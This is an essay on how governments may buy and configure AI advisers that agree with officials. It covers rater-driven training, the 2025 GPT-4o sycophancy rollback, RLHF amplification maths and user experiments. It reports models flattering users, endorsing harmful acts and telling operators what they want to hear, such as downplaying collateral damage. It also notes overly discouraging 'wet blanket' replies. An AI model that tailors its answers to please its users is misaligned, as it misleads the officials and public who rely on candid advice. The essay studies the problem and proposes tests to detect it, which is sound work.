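# Why governments may buy and configure AI advisers that agree with them, and what could counter it

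## What an agreeable AI adviser is and how a government comes to have one

An AI adviser is a language model, or a product built around one, that an official consults on a decision. It is agreeable if its assessments or recommendations lean towards what the official already favours. Heads of government, ministers and military commanders have begun to use AI advisers for policy analysis and second opinions. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo on military AI risk by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, lists telling operators what they want to hear as one way the systems can fail. Its example is a system that plays down expected collateral damage because an accurate figure would complicate the mission.

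A hypothetical defence minister favours a naval blockade after a neighbouring state occupies a disputed island. She asks her AI assistant whether the neighbour will back down, and adds that she expects it to.

The assistant may agree with her and reply that the adversary probably will. If she then tells it to write two pages making the case for a blockade, it may obey but still disagree, putting the odds of success at one in four in the last line. Another assistant may decline to discuss a military operation at all, which doesn't reveal whether it would have agreed with her, so willingness to answer is a separate property. Agreement, obedience and willingness to answer are easy to confuse because all three make a tool pleasant to use, but a ministry that gets tired of refusals and buys a more willing model has not necessarily bought one that flatters it. The only real overlap is that obedience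 to her staff can produce agreement with her, if they have instructed the assistant never to question government policy.

Agreement is not a fault in itself. If the intelligence shows an adversary short of fuel and looking for a way out, "yes, probably" is the right answer. The fault is sycophancy, which some writers define more broadly than others. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) includes flattery and the avoidance of any challenge to the user. Kwik (2025), writing about military planning tools in *Digital Yes-Men*, defines it as the tendency of an AI system to align its output with the user's view even if that view is incorrect. That definition is hard to apply to the minister's question, because nobody can mark the assistant's answer wrong on the day she reads it. Georgetown University's CSET, a security research centre, gives "What will the enemy do?" as its example of a question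 whose uncertainty no system can remove. For forecasts, sycophancy is better defined as a model's tendency to fit its answer to the user's view or wishes when the evidence does not warrant that answer.

A tester can check whether an AI adviser is agreeable without knowing how events will turn out. In a paired-prompt test, the tester asks the same question several times, changes only the view the user claims to hold, and counts how often the answer changes. Suppose the adviser puts the chance that an adversary will withdraw at 70 per cent for a minister who favours a blockade and at 40 per cent for one who opposes it. The facts about the adversary are the same in both cases, so they cannot explain a gap that wide.

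An adviser can pass this test and still be agreeable. A model might lean hawkish no matter who is asking. If a hawkish minister tries three products and keeps that one, she has an adviser that agrees with her, even though the model never adjusts to her. An adviser can therefore be agreeable because of how the model responds to its user or because of which model the user ends up with.

### From the developer to the minister's desk

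A language model is a program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to continue a piece of text plausibly. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further, partly on people's ratings. Paid raters, or ordinary users with a thumbs-up button, judge the model's answers. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and then adjusts the assistant so that the reward model scores its answers higher. No step in this process measures whether a forecast came true. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), answers that agree with the user often score higher than answers that disagree.

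A ministry may get the finished model directly from the developer, or as part of a larger product built by a reseller or integrator. Anthropic's model Claude, for instance, is reportedly part of the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir supplies to the Pentagon. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite Claude as a commercial model that may not have had enough testing for such work. The agency signs the contract and sets the terms of use. The model is then given a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that it receives before the user's question. The developer, the agency and the minister's own staff can each write part of this prompt, while the minister sees only a box to type in.

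Selection pressure is any process of rating, buying, renewing or configuring that makes one kind of model more likely to stay in use. It can act in training, where the answers that raters liked shape the next version, and at purchase and renewal, when an agency asks its staff which product they found useful. It can also act through configuration, because an aide who has seen the minister dismiss caveats can write an instruction to leave them out. The minister's daily choice of which tool to open can have the same effect. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried three assistants, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

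These choices differ greatly in how closely they follow one person's preferences. Training averages the preferences of many raters, so any lean it produces is general. A purchase is slow, involves many people and leaves records. Configuration and daily choice can follow a single official's preferences within a week, probably without anyone outside her office noticing.

Most of a government's offices can end up with an agreeable AI assistant even if everyone in them wants candid advice. Suppose every office uses either a challenging assistant or an agreeable one. Each quarter, 10 per cent of the offices with the challenging assistant switch, mostly because it seemed unhelpful, and 5 per cent of those with the agreeable one switch, for various reasons. The shares stop changing when equal numbers of offices switch each way. If *a* is the share of offices with the agreeable assistant, then 0.05*a*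 = 0.10(1 − *a*), so *a* = 2/3, and two-thirds of offices have the agreeable assistant. The percentages are invented, but the result depends only on their ratio.

The ratio can also favour the challenging assistant, because offices will drop the agreeable one faster if events quickly expose bad advice. Much therefore depends on how soon errors show. TechTarget's *AI sycophancy*, a guide for executives, notes that in training, approval is easier to measure than whether the advice led to a good decision, which users can judge only later. The minister may wait months to learn whether the adversary backs down, and if she never imposes the blockade, she will not find out. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) argues that developers have little reason to correct the tendency to agree, because it encourages people to adopt the product and keep using it.

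### Leaders who consult AI

The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in formalizing the arrangement. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026, and of the boards of federal bodies and government companies, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government*. *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, reports that in April 2026 the government set out to move half of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI systems carry out multi-step tasks with some autonomy.

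On 2 September 2026, the UAE cabinet launched a "Cabinet AI Advisor". It consists of 32 assistants that analyse policies and legislation, assess their likely impact, make recommendations, and work with ministers round the clock to follow up on decisions, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government decision-making* (2026). The same meeting approved a system for issuing decisions with the support of agentic AI. According to Al Amir's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (2026), Sheikh Mohammed said the aim was a more efficient government with faster and more accurate decisions. A ministry can easily measure how long a decision took, but it is much harder to establish whether a policy recommendation was accurate, and ministers may end up judging accuracy by whether the advice seemed sound to them. Nine days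 later, experts from a government training programme told the state news agency WAM that the system would not replace ministers' judgement, and one of them, Sultan AlRaeesi, called for governance covering transparency, validation and accountability (*Emirati experts*, 2026). These accounts describe what the system is for, but it would be far more informative to know how often it contradicts a minister and what happens when it does.

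Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, has consulted AI as a personal habit rather than through an institution. He told Dagens Industri in August 2025 that he used AI tools "quite often", if only for a second opinion. According to *AI in government?* (Thanh Danh, 2025), he gave the examples of asking what others had done and "should we think the complete opposite?" His spokesperson said that no sensitive information went into the tools, according to UNN's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT*. Kristersson remains in office after parliament confirmed him again on 30 November 2026, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Kristersson wird erneut Regierungschef in Schweden* (2026).

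His second question is a fairly good one to put to an assistant. TechTarget recommends that executives ask for the strongest case for the opposite conclusion. It cites an AI Security Institute study in which models showed almost no sycophancy when users asked a question, and 24 percentage points more when users stated the same claim. The gap widened as users sounded more certain. But a model that argues the opposite because the prime minister asked it to is following his instructions. The objections it lists are useful, but he doesn't learn whether it would have raised any of them unprompted or how much weight they deserve.

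The military example is weaker than it first looked. In October 2025 Major General William Taylor, then acting commander of the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters that "Chat and I are really close lately". According to DefenseScoop's *Eighth Army commander eyes generative AI to inform how he leads*, he said he was trying to build models to help with decisions, including personal ones that affect his organisation and its readiness. An Eighth Army spokesman, quoted in The Blaze's *US Army says it is not replacing 'human decision-making' with AI*, later said that Taylor used no AI tools for personnel, operational or command decisions and had only experimented with them to learn. The Eighth Army had an obvious interest in issuing this correction, so the truth could lie between the two accounts.

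Leaders consult these systems, or at least say they do. Their statements give no evidence of whether the answers favoured their views, so we have to infer that from theory and from other people's behaviour.

### Prendergast's yes-men

The theory comes from labour economics. Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) showed that workers gain by conforming to a supervisor's opinion when the firm relies on subjective evaluation. This incentive follows from the firm's own need to get effort out of them. The model, which the economist Robin Hanson explains plainly in his essay *Why Yes Men*, applies easily to the minister.

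She needs a number *X*, such as how many weeks the adversary can hold out. She has a rough estimate, *B*, and an analyst can work to produce a better one, *S*. The harder he works, the smaller its error. If nobody will ever learn *X*, she can judge him only by how close his estimate is to hers. This works well as long as he knows nothing about *B*. Both estimates scatter around the truth, so his best way to match hers is to get as close to the truth as he can, and he therefore works hard and reports honestly.

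The analyst's advice becomes distorted when he can find out what the minister thinks, and a simplified model shows by how much. Suppose the errors in his estimate *S* and her opinion *B* are independent and normally distributed, with variances *s*² and *b*². He also gets a hint about *B*, which has its own error with variance *h*², and nobody has any other information. An analyst who cared only about *X* would give the hint a weight of *s*²/(*s*² + *b*² + *h*²) and his own estimate the rest, because the minister's opinion carries some information. If she rewards closeness to *B*, his best weight on the hint rises to (*s*² + *b*²)/(*s*² + *b*² + *h*²). The difference is *b*²/(*s*² + *b*² + *h*²), so the distortion is larger when the minister is worse informed.

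With equal variances, suppose his own work points to 12 weeks and the hint points to 6. His honest report would be 10 weeks, but the reward leads him to report 8. If she has announced her view outright, *h*² is zero. His honest report would then be 9 weeks, but the reward leads him to report 6, which is her own number and uses none of his work.

Hanson bases his objection on that last case. In this model, a boss should hide her opinion until the last moment, but real bosses with yes-men usually make theirs plain. He suggests that they are displaying dominance, or that their own bosses will think less of them if their subordinates disagree with them. Either explanation could apply in a ministry.

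Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up incentive contracts to keep its workers honest, and that the pressure to conform tends to centralise decisions. *Dysmemic Pressure* (2025), a preprint on how organisations filter information, attributes yes-men to the structure of evaluation rather than to weak character, and adds that a report contradicting the boss may lead to an audit of the subordinate's reasoning. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, disputed that the trade-off is unavoidable, showing that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and truthful reports. Block (2001), arguing from a free-market position in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, replied that firms full of yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, and that the real problem lies in government, where such feedback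 is absent or very weak. He overstates this, since governments do lose elections and wars, but those results arrive late and reflect hundreds of decisions at once, so they do little to distinguish a good adviser from an agreeable one.

Much of the model applies to the minister's AI assistant. The minister judges answers that she cannot check, so the most readily available standard is her own opinion. She also tends to state that opinion in her question, which is the case where *h*² is zero.

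The incentive to please the minister, however, lies with the assistant's supplier. The assistant has no salary or promotion at stake and does not shirk, so nobody needs to compare its estimate with the minister's to make it work. Any lean towards her comes from its training and instructions. The supplier has a contract that the agency can renew or cancel, and it can change the next version of the model to protect that contract. One minister's displeasure has little effect on a large developer's business, but it matters more to an integrator with a single government customer.

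An agency can also test software in ways that would be awkward or impossible with a human adviser. Before buying a model, it can test it on several hundred past questions with known outcomes, provided the answers were not in the training data. It can also ask the same question twice, with the minister's view reversed the second time. A human analyst would remember the first answer, but a model's first answer does not affect its second if each run starts afresh. These checks give the buyer a standard other than the minister's opinion, and Prendergast's mechanism arises from the lack of one.

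The model applies directly to the people around the tool. The aide who writes the system prompt and the official who recommends renewal both have careers to protect. They know what the minister thinks about the blockade, and she will judge them partly by how good she finds the assistant.

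## The 2025 ChatGPT update that user ratings made flattering

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, finished rolling out an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described the new version's answers as overly supportive but disingenuous. The company's longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), added that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. No official or aide was involved, so the episode shows fairly clearly what training on user ratings can do alone.

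The update combined several changes, including fresher data, a revised memory of earlier conversations and a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the last stage of training, OpenAI scores the model's answers with several such signals, which cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the finished model. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If so, even slightly biased ratings could have done damage, because adding them also diluted the primary signal.

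OpenAI wrote only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Neither account compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it is unknown how much of the flattery came from them. ChatGPT's memory feature may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

Before the launch, the offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and tracking their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between paired answers and their patterns of use. These users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI's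 release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company released the update despite the testers' doubts because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision wrong.

The A/B test was unlikely to catch this fault because it counted thumbs-up ratings, which the model had just been trained to earn. A good result was likely whether or not the answers had improved. A ministry has the same problem if it tries out an assistant and then asks its staff how useful they found it. Only the expert testers noticed anything, and under OpenAI's procedure their unease could not block a release.

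By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that there was a problem with the model's behaviour. Late that night its engineers changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company then promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B results look good, add sycophancy tests to its release checks, give hands-on testing more weight, and announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

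In its first account, OpenAI also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let them choose among several default personalities. These two promises would help a minister less. She could still be satisfied after a year without knowing whether the forecasts were right, and she could choose the personality that argues least.

### How a small preference becomes a large lean

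Developers commonly turn comparisons between answers into rewards with a formula called the Bradley-Terry model. If answer 1 has reward *r*₁ and answer 2 has reward *r*₂, the chance that a rater prefers answer 1 is the logistic function of the difference:

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

If two answers have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. It describes OpenAI's new signal only loosely, because users give a thumbs-up to a single answer rather than choosing between two, but it shows how the lean towards flattery arises.

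Suppose that raters value accuracy at 1.0 and agreement with the user at 0.4. The minister tells her assistant that the strait off the disputed island is 30 kilometres wide, when it is 50. A reply that corrects her scores 1.0 and one that agrees scores 0.4, so raters who can check the width on a map will prefer the agreeing reply in only 1/(1 + e^0.6), or 35 per cent, of comparisons.

Now she says that the adversary will back down, and the evidence suggests that it won't. Raters can't look that up, but they may notice that one answer is more carefully argued, so accuracy still counts for something, say 0.2. Agreement is worth 0.4, as it was in the case of the strait, so the answer that agrees with her wins 1/(1 + e^−0.2), or 55 per cent, of comparisons. It does so because raters have lost most of their ability to reward the better answer, not because they like agreement more.

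Training magnifies the slight 55 per cent preference for agreement. In the idealized form of the training step, the developer multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(reward/0.1) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The 0.1 controls how far training may move the model from its starting point, and a smaller number allows more movement. The weights are e^4 for agreement and e^2 for dissent, a ratio of 7.4 to 1, so a model that agreed half the time before training agrees 88 per cent of the time afterwards. For the question about the strait, the weights are e^4 for wrong agreement and e^10 for correct dissent, and wrong agreement falls to about a quarter of 1 per cent.

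Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved the general version of this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Training increases agreement with false views exactly when the agreeing answers carry more of this exponential weight, on average, than the correcting ones. The outcome also depends on how often the model agreed before training. With the same 7.4 to 1 ratio, a model that wrongly agreed only 1 per cent of the time would end up agreeing about 7 per cent of the time. Ratings therefore have little effect where a model already has a firm answer. But a model may well be close to evenly split on whether an adversary will back down, so forecasts are vulnerable both because raters don't know the answer and because the model itself is uncertain.

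Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement with the user. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the rest. Ratings therefore correct errors on most questions of this kind but reinforce them on a large minority. That minority is probably larger for questions whose answers are unknown, although the experiment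 did not test any.

The same paper derives the smallest change to the reward that stops training from increasing agreement, which is a penalty on agreeing answers. In the invented example, a penalty of 0.2 restores the even split. But the penalty applies only to prompts where the user's view is false, and nobody can know at the time whether the minister's forecast is false.

### What raters reward in practice

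Evidence that people's ratings favour agreement goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The study used 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset that Anthropic had collected for training assistants. A language model labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model then estimated how much each feature changed the chance that the rater had chosen an answer. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, which is roughly the size of the lean in the invented example.

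A second experiment in the paper tested whether crowd-workers without internet access could tell correct answers from persuasive false ones. For each of 266 common misconceptions, sorted by difficulty, they chose between a persuasive answer that endorsed it and an answer that corrected it with an explanation. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, showed a similar pattern, and scored the endorsement higher 45 per cent of the time on the hardest items. When the correction came without an explanation, the endorsement scored higher 95 per cent of the time. Sharma and colleagues had picked the endorsements from thousands of attempts for their persuasiveness, so an average assistant's endorsements would probably score lower. Even so, an adviser that contradicts a minister without explaining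 why is likely to get poor ratings, even when it is right.

Training on such ratings had mixed effects. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers reduced some kinds of sycophancy, but other kinds grew during Claude 2's actual training. Some sycophancy was present before that stage of training, so ratings cannot be the whole cause.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Meta, presents the most serious challenge to the simple story. The researchers count agreement as sycophantic only where the user's claim deserved correction or qualification. They graded answers in three sets of human ratings: HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used; Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers from competing models; and Community Alignment, which gathers judgements from five countries.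 For each set, they subtracted the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the less agreeable answer from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one.

| Type of user claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
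| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets, and many of the larger gaps appear where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the explanation that people generally prefer flattery and teach it to models. That seems fair for the ratings as a whole, but for an adviser on foreign policy the relevant category is contested factual claims, where substantial evidence points both ways. In two of the three datasets the gap for these claims is 8 to 10 points, about the same as the 55 to 45 split in the invented example, which was enough to produce 88 per cent agreement. The comparison is rough, because the gaps are not adjusted for other differences between the answers and the Meta study did not train a model on the ratings.

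Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings reward agreement most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, since a rater who shares the mistake will favour the answer that repeats it. The table offers some support. Agreement with invalid moral claims has its largest advantage in Chatbot Arena, where real users vote for the answers they personally prefer. Arena's gap also grew from 7.8 points on low-stakes claims to 16.3 on high-stakes ones, while the gap in HH-RLHF, where paid workers judged as if they had written the requests, shrank from 12.5 to 2.9. The datasets differ in many other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive. If the conjecture holds, a minister's thumbs-up on a reply to her own question is about the worst kind of rating to train on.

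Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for replacing human raters with an AI judge, but the Meta study suggests that an AI judge's criteria can also encourage sycophancy. Its researchers had a language model write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." The researchers then trained a small model on 20 such values, once with each value emphasized and once with its opposite emphasized. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 per cent when the values were emphasized and 36.9 per cent when their opposites were. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked values that were likely to produce it; 20 values picked at random moved the results in both directions. An agency that writes its own criteria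 for a "supportive" assistant could still reward sycophancy without noticing.

### Developers' measurements since the episode

Sycophancy has fallen in OpenAI's own tests. In the system card, a safety document released with GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI reported a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main model and 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, where lower is better. In early tests on live traffic, sycophantic answers were 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying ones. But OpenAI still uses user preferences, alongside measured correctness and other signals, to continuously train GPT-5's router, which decides which of several models will answer a question.

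Anthropic likewise reports that sycophancy is "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. In testing, the company also found a slight increase in "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. A minister would gain little from replacing an assistant that praises every plan with one that criticizes every plan, since neither would help her distinguish good plans from bad ones.

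*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an outside audit, also found less sycophancy and less reinforcement of delusions in ChatGPT-5 than in ChatGPT-4o when both were tested through the ordinary chat interface, though substantial levels remained even in updated models. The auditors also tested one API endpoint, the connection through which other software calls a model, twice, two months apart, and its behaviour reversed completely. Government products built by an integrator typically use such a connection. The results of a test that an agency runs before signing a contract may therefore no longer hold for the model its officials are using a few months later.

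These results do not form a single trend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions generally that graders, datasets and policies change, so safety scores from earlier cards are mostly not comparable with newer ones. Comparing companies is even harder unless someone runs the same test on all their models. The Meta study did this with 14 models from five developers, using prompts designed to draw out agreement. None of the models was newer than early 2026. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 per cent to 47.88 per cent. This wide range is encouraging for buyers because it means the choice of model can matter more than any feature that all language models share.

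The same test is relevant to ChatGPT's memory feature, which OpenAI had suspected of contributing to the flattery. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Without any profile, the average rate was 34.2 per cent when the user's tone signalled little openness to disagreement and 14.0 per cent when it signalled a lot. The users were synthetic, so these figures are not estimates of what happens in offices. But both conditions would be present if an assistant stored a profile of a minister who showed little openness to disagreement.

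### Officials as raters

Officials already get whatever bias the public's ratings have produced in a chatbot. Anyone in a ministry who asked ChatGPT for advice on the last weekend of April 2025 got the flattering version, even if they had never rated an answer. Officials' own ratings could add to this bias if they were used to train the model, choose between suppliers or decide whether to renew a contract. US rules already require agencies' contracts for language models to include a feedback channel, but a channel for reporting bad answers need not be used for any of these purposes.

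Training on officials' ratings would be the most powerful way to make an AI adviser agree with them, but probably only if the supplier maintained a separate version for the government. A few thousand officials' ratings would have little effect among those of hundreds of millions of consumers. In a separate version, all the ratings would come from officials judging answers to their own prompts, including a few senior people whose opinions their colleagues know.

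Choosing between suppliers involves no training, but it can magnify a small preference just as effectively. Suppose a ministry compares a candid assistant with an agreeable one on questions like the minister's forecast, where an answer that wrongly agrees wins 55 per cent of comparisons, and buys whichever assistant wins more often. The agreeable product wins a majority about four times in five with 100 independent comparisons, and almost every time with 1,000. A procurement office would normally regard the larger trial as more rigorous, but here it makes the ministry more likely to choose the wrong product.

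The buyer can fix this by changing the mix of questions. If more than about a quarter of them are checkable, like the one about the strait, where the agreeing answer wins only 35 per cent of the time, the candid assistant should win overall. Adding checkable questions helps much less in training, because a reward model scores each answer in relation to its own prompt. A model trained on those scores can learn to correct the minister about distances and still agree with her about the enemy.

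Renewal should be the easiest of the three decisions to base on accuracy, because some outcomes are known by then. But the agency can do this only if someone has recorded the assistant's forecasts and compared them with events. Otherwise, it has to rely on usage figures and satisfaction surveys, which are similar to the measures that led OpenAI to release its update.

OpenAI's quick recovery would also be hard to repeat inside a government. The company noticed the fault within two days, but hundreds of millions of people were using the product and many complained in public. An assistant on a classified network might have a few hundred users, who aren't allowed to post its answers online. The flattery of April 2025 was also crude enough for ordinary people to recognize. If an assistant tells a minister that an adversary has a 70 per cent chance of backing down when the evidence supports 55,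 the minister can't see the error in the answer itself. Only a paired-prompt test or a long record of forecasts would reveal it.

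## Experiments on whether people choose an adviser that agrees with them

Two papers from 2026 studied how people respond to an assistant that takes their side. This is more direct evidence than ratings collected by developers, because raters compare two answers and don't choose an adviser to keep. The papers' conclusions seem to conflict. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Myra Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March, concluded that people trust and prefer assistants that affirm them. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, May 2026) concluded that people do not want more sycophancy than they already get. It also found that advice from a measurably sycophantic model moved decisions away from people's first inclinations.

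If the first paper is right about people in general, a minister who tries several assistants will tend to keep the one that flatters her. The second paper suggests that she would like flattery only up to a point.

### Advice on personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models endorsed something the user had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 requests for personal advice that a Reddit user or a professional columnist had already answered. In the preprint's tables, among answers that took a clear side, humans endorsed the user's action 39.1 per cent of the time and the models 77.2 to 94.3 per cent. The models' average is 87 per cent, 48 percentage points above the human rate and more than double it. The abstract describes the models as affirming users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. The tables show that this difference is in percentage points,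 although the wording sounds like a relative increase, which would take the human rate only to about 58 per cent. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* repeats the 49 per cent in its text but correctly describes the chart in percentage points.

The size of the gap also depends on which answers are counted. The researchers left out answers that took no clear side, which made up more than half of each model's answers and two-thirds of the human ones. If those are included, the preprint's counts give an endorsement rate of 12 per cent for humans and 25 per cent for the average model. The gap is wider for open disagreement, as humans told the user that the action was wrong in 19 per cent of all answers and the average model in 3 per cent.

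These figures show only that models agree more than people do, because endorsement is not sycophantic if the user behaved well. In a second test, the models read 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, and sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. On 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, they endorsed the act in 47 per cent of the answers that took a side.

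The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply telling them they were either in the right or in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat. This experiment used two assistants, both running on GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one to regard the user's conduct as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to regard it as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

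After the live chat, people who had talked to the affirming assistant were more convinced that they were in the right, by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale. They were 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers 9 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use the assistant again. The effects on conviction and on willingness to repair the relationship were both larger in the imagined disputes.

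Neither telling participants that the reply came from an AI nor giving it a more machine-like tone weakened the effect on their judgement. Participants who saw the adviser as more objective were more strongly affected. In the live chat, 7 per cent of those who used the affirming assistant spontaneously called it objective or unbiased, compared with 8 per cent of those who used the critical one. A warning label on the minister's screen would therefore probably do little to weaken the effect, and her impression that the assistant is even-handed is weak evidence that it is.

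Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a neutral assistant. People may have rated the critical assistant lower because it called their behaviour immoral, which few competent advisers would do after hearing one side of a story. Each participant also used only one assistant, so "preferred" means that one group gave higher ratings than another.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, adds a neutral assistant and a direct choice between assistants. Its longest experiment divided 1,364 Americans into four groups for three weeks. Three groups discussed personal problems with an affirming, a neutral or a challenging assistant in 12 sessions, and the fourth had no assistant. The model tended to validate users even without instructions to do so, so the researchers had to run each of the neutral assistant's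 answers through the model a second time to remove the validating language.

People who used the affirming assistant found their conversations more helpful than the other two groups did, felt better afterwards and intended more strongly to act on the advice. They were no more certain of their views than people who used the neutral assistant. They felt more understood from the start, and this feeling grew faster, although the assistant kept no memory of earlier sessions. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the assistant as to friends and family. The gap between these two inclinations was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale, a modest effect.

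In the team's choice experiment, participants had a short conversation with each of the three assistants, without knowing which was which, and then chose one. A narrow majority picked the affirming assistant. Those who picked it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. In a separate experiment with 391 people, the affirming assistant scored well above the neutral one on emotional support and about the same on information. So a ministry may end up with a different product depending on whether it asks staff if they were satisfied with an assistant or if they learned anything from it.

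Ibrahim and colleagues also report a follow-up with 1,099 people who discussed interpersonal conflicts. Compared with a neutral assistant, the affirming one did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The follow-up measured different outcomes from the Science paper, but its result suggests that some of the effect on judgement in that paper came from the critical assistant pushing people towards an apology.

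### Advice on other decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann tested less personal decisions. They took 30 tasks from earlier economics research, including investing money, forecasting a company's earnings, sharing a few dollars with a stranger and judging a policy that raises incomes but causes inflation. Each of 1,510 American adults did ten of them, most with small cash rewards.

For each task, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided alone or chatted with an assistant for up to four minutes before deciding. The chat opened with an editable message to the assistant that stated the participant's leaning, much as the minister tells her adviser that she expects the adversary to back down. The baseline assistant had a prompt designed to imitate products like ChatGPT. A more sycophantic version had the same prompt plus one sentence instructing it to help people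 feel confident in their leaning and their reasons.

The baseline assistant was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration that supported the participant's leaning than one that opposed it, and on average 62 per cent of the considerations it raised were supportive. For the more sycophantic version, these figures were 59 points and 77 per cent.

To measure the effect on decisions, the researchers compared the final choices of people who had first leaned in opposite directions. Without AI, the two groups ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how widely choices on a task normally vary). The baseline assistant narrowed that gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. Its estimated effect was to narrow the gap in 25 of the 30 tasks, though the effect was statistically significant in only ten. The more sycophantic assistant narrowed the gap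 by 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 84.7 per cent correctly predicted that the assistant would be sycophantic. But 82.3 per cent also predicted that it would push people further towards their initial leanings. The baseline assistant in fact moderated choices, and sycophancy worked against that moderation. Only six of the researchers expected both results.

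The most likely explanation is that a biased adviser can still be informative. Over a third of the considerations the baseline assistant raised went against the user's leaning, and people are more likely to have overlooked those. For instance, when one participant was inclined to sign up for more paid counting jobs, the assistant encouraged him but warned that repetitive work often takes longer than people expect. On tasks with a correct answer, the baseline assistant reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. If the minister's assistant supports the blockade but also mentions that the adversary can resupply by air, the minister may be better off than if she had consulted nobody.

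Participants' confidence was a poor guide to which assistant was better. Both versions made participants more confident in their decisions, but the more sycophantic one raised confidence more and appeared to reduce errors less.

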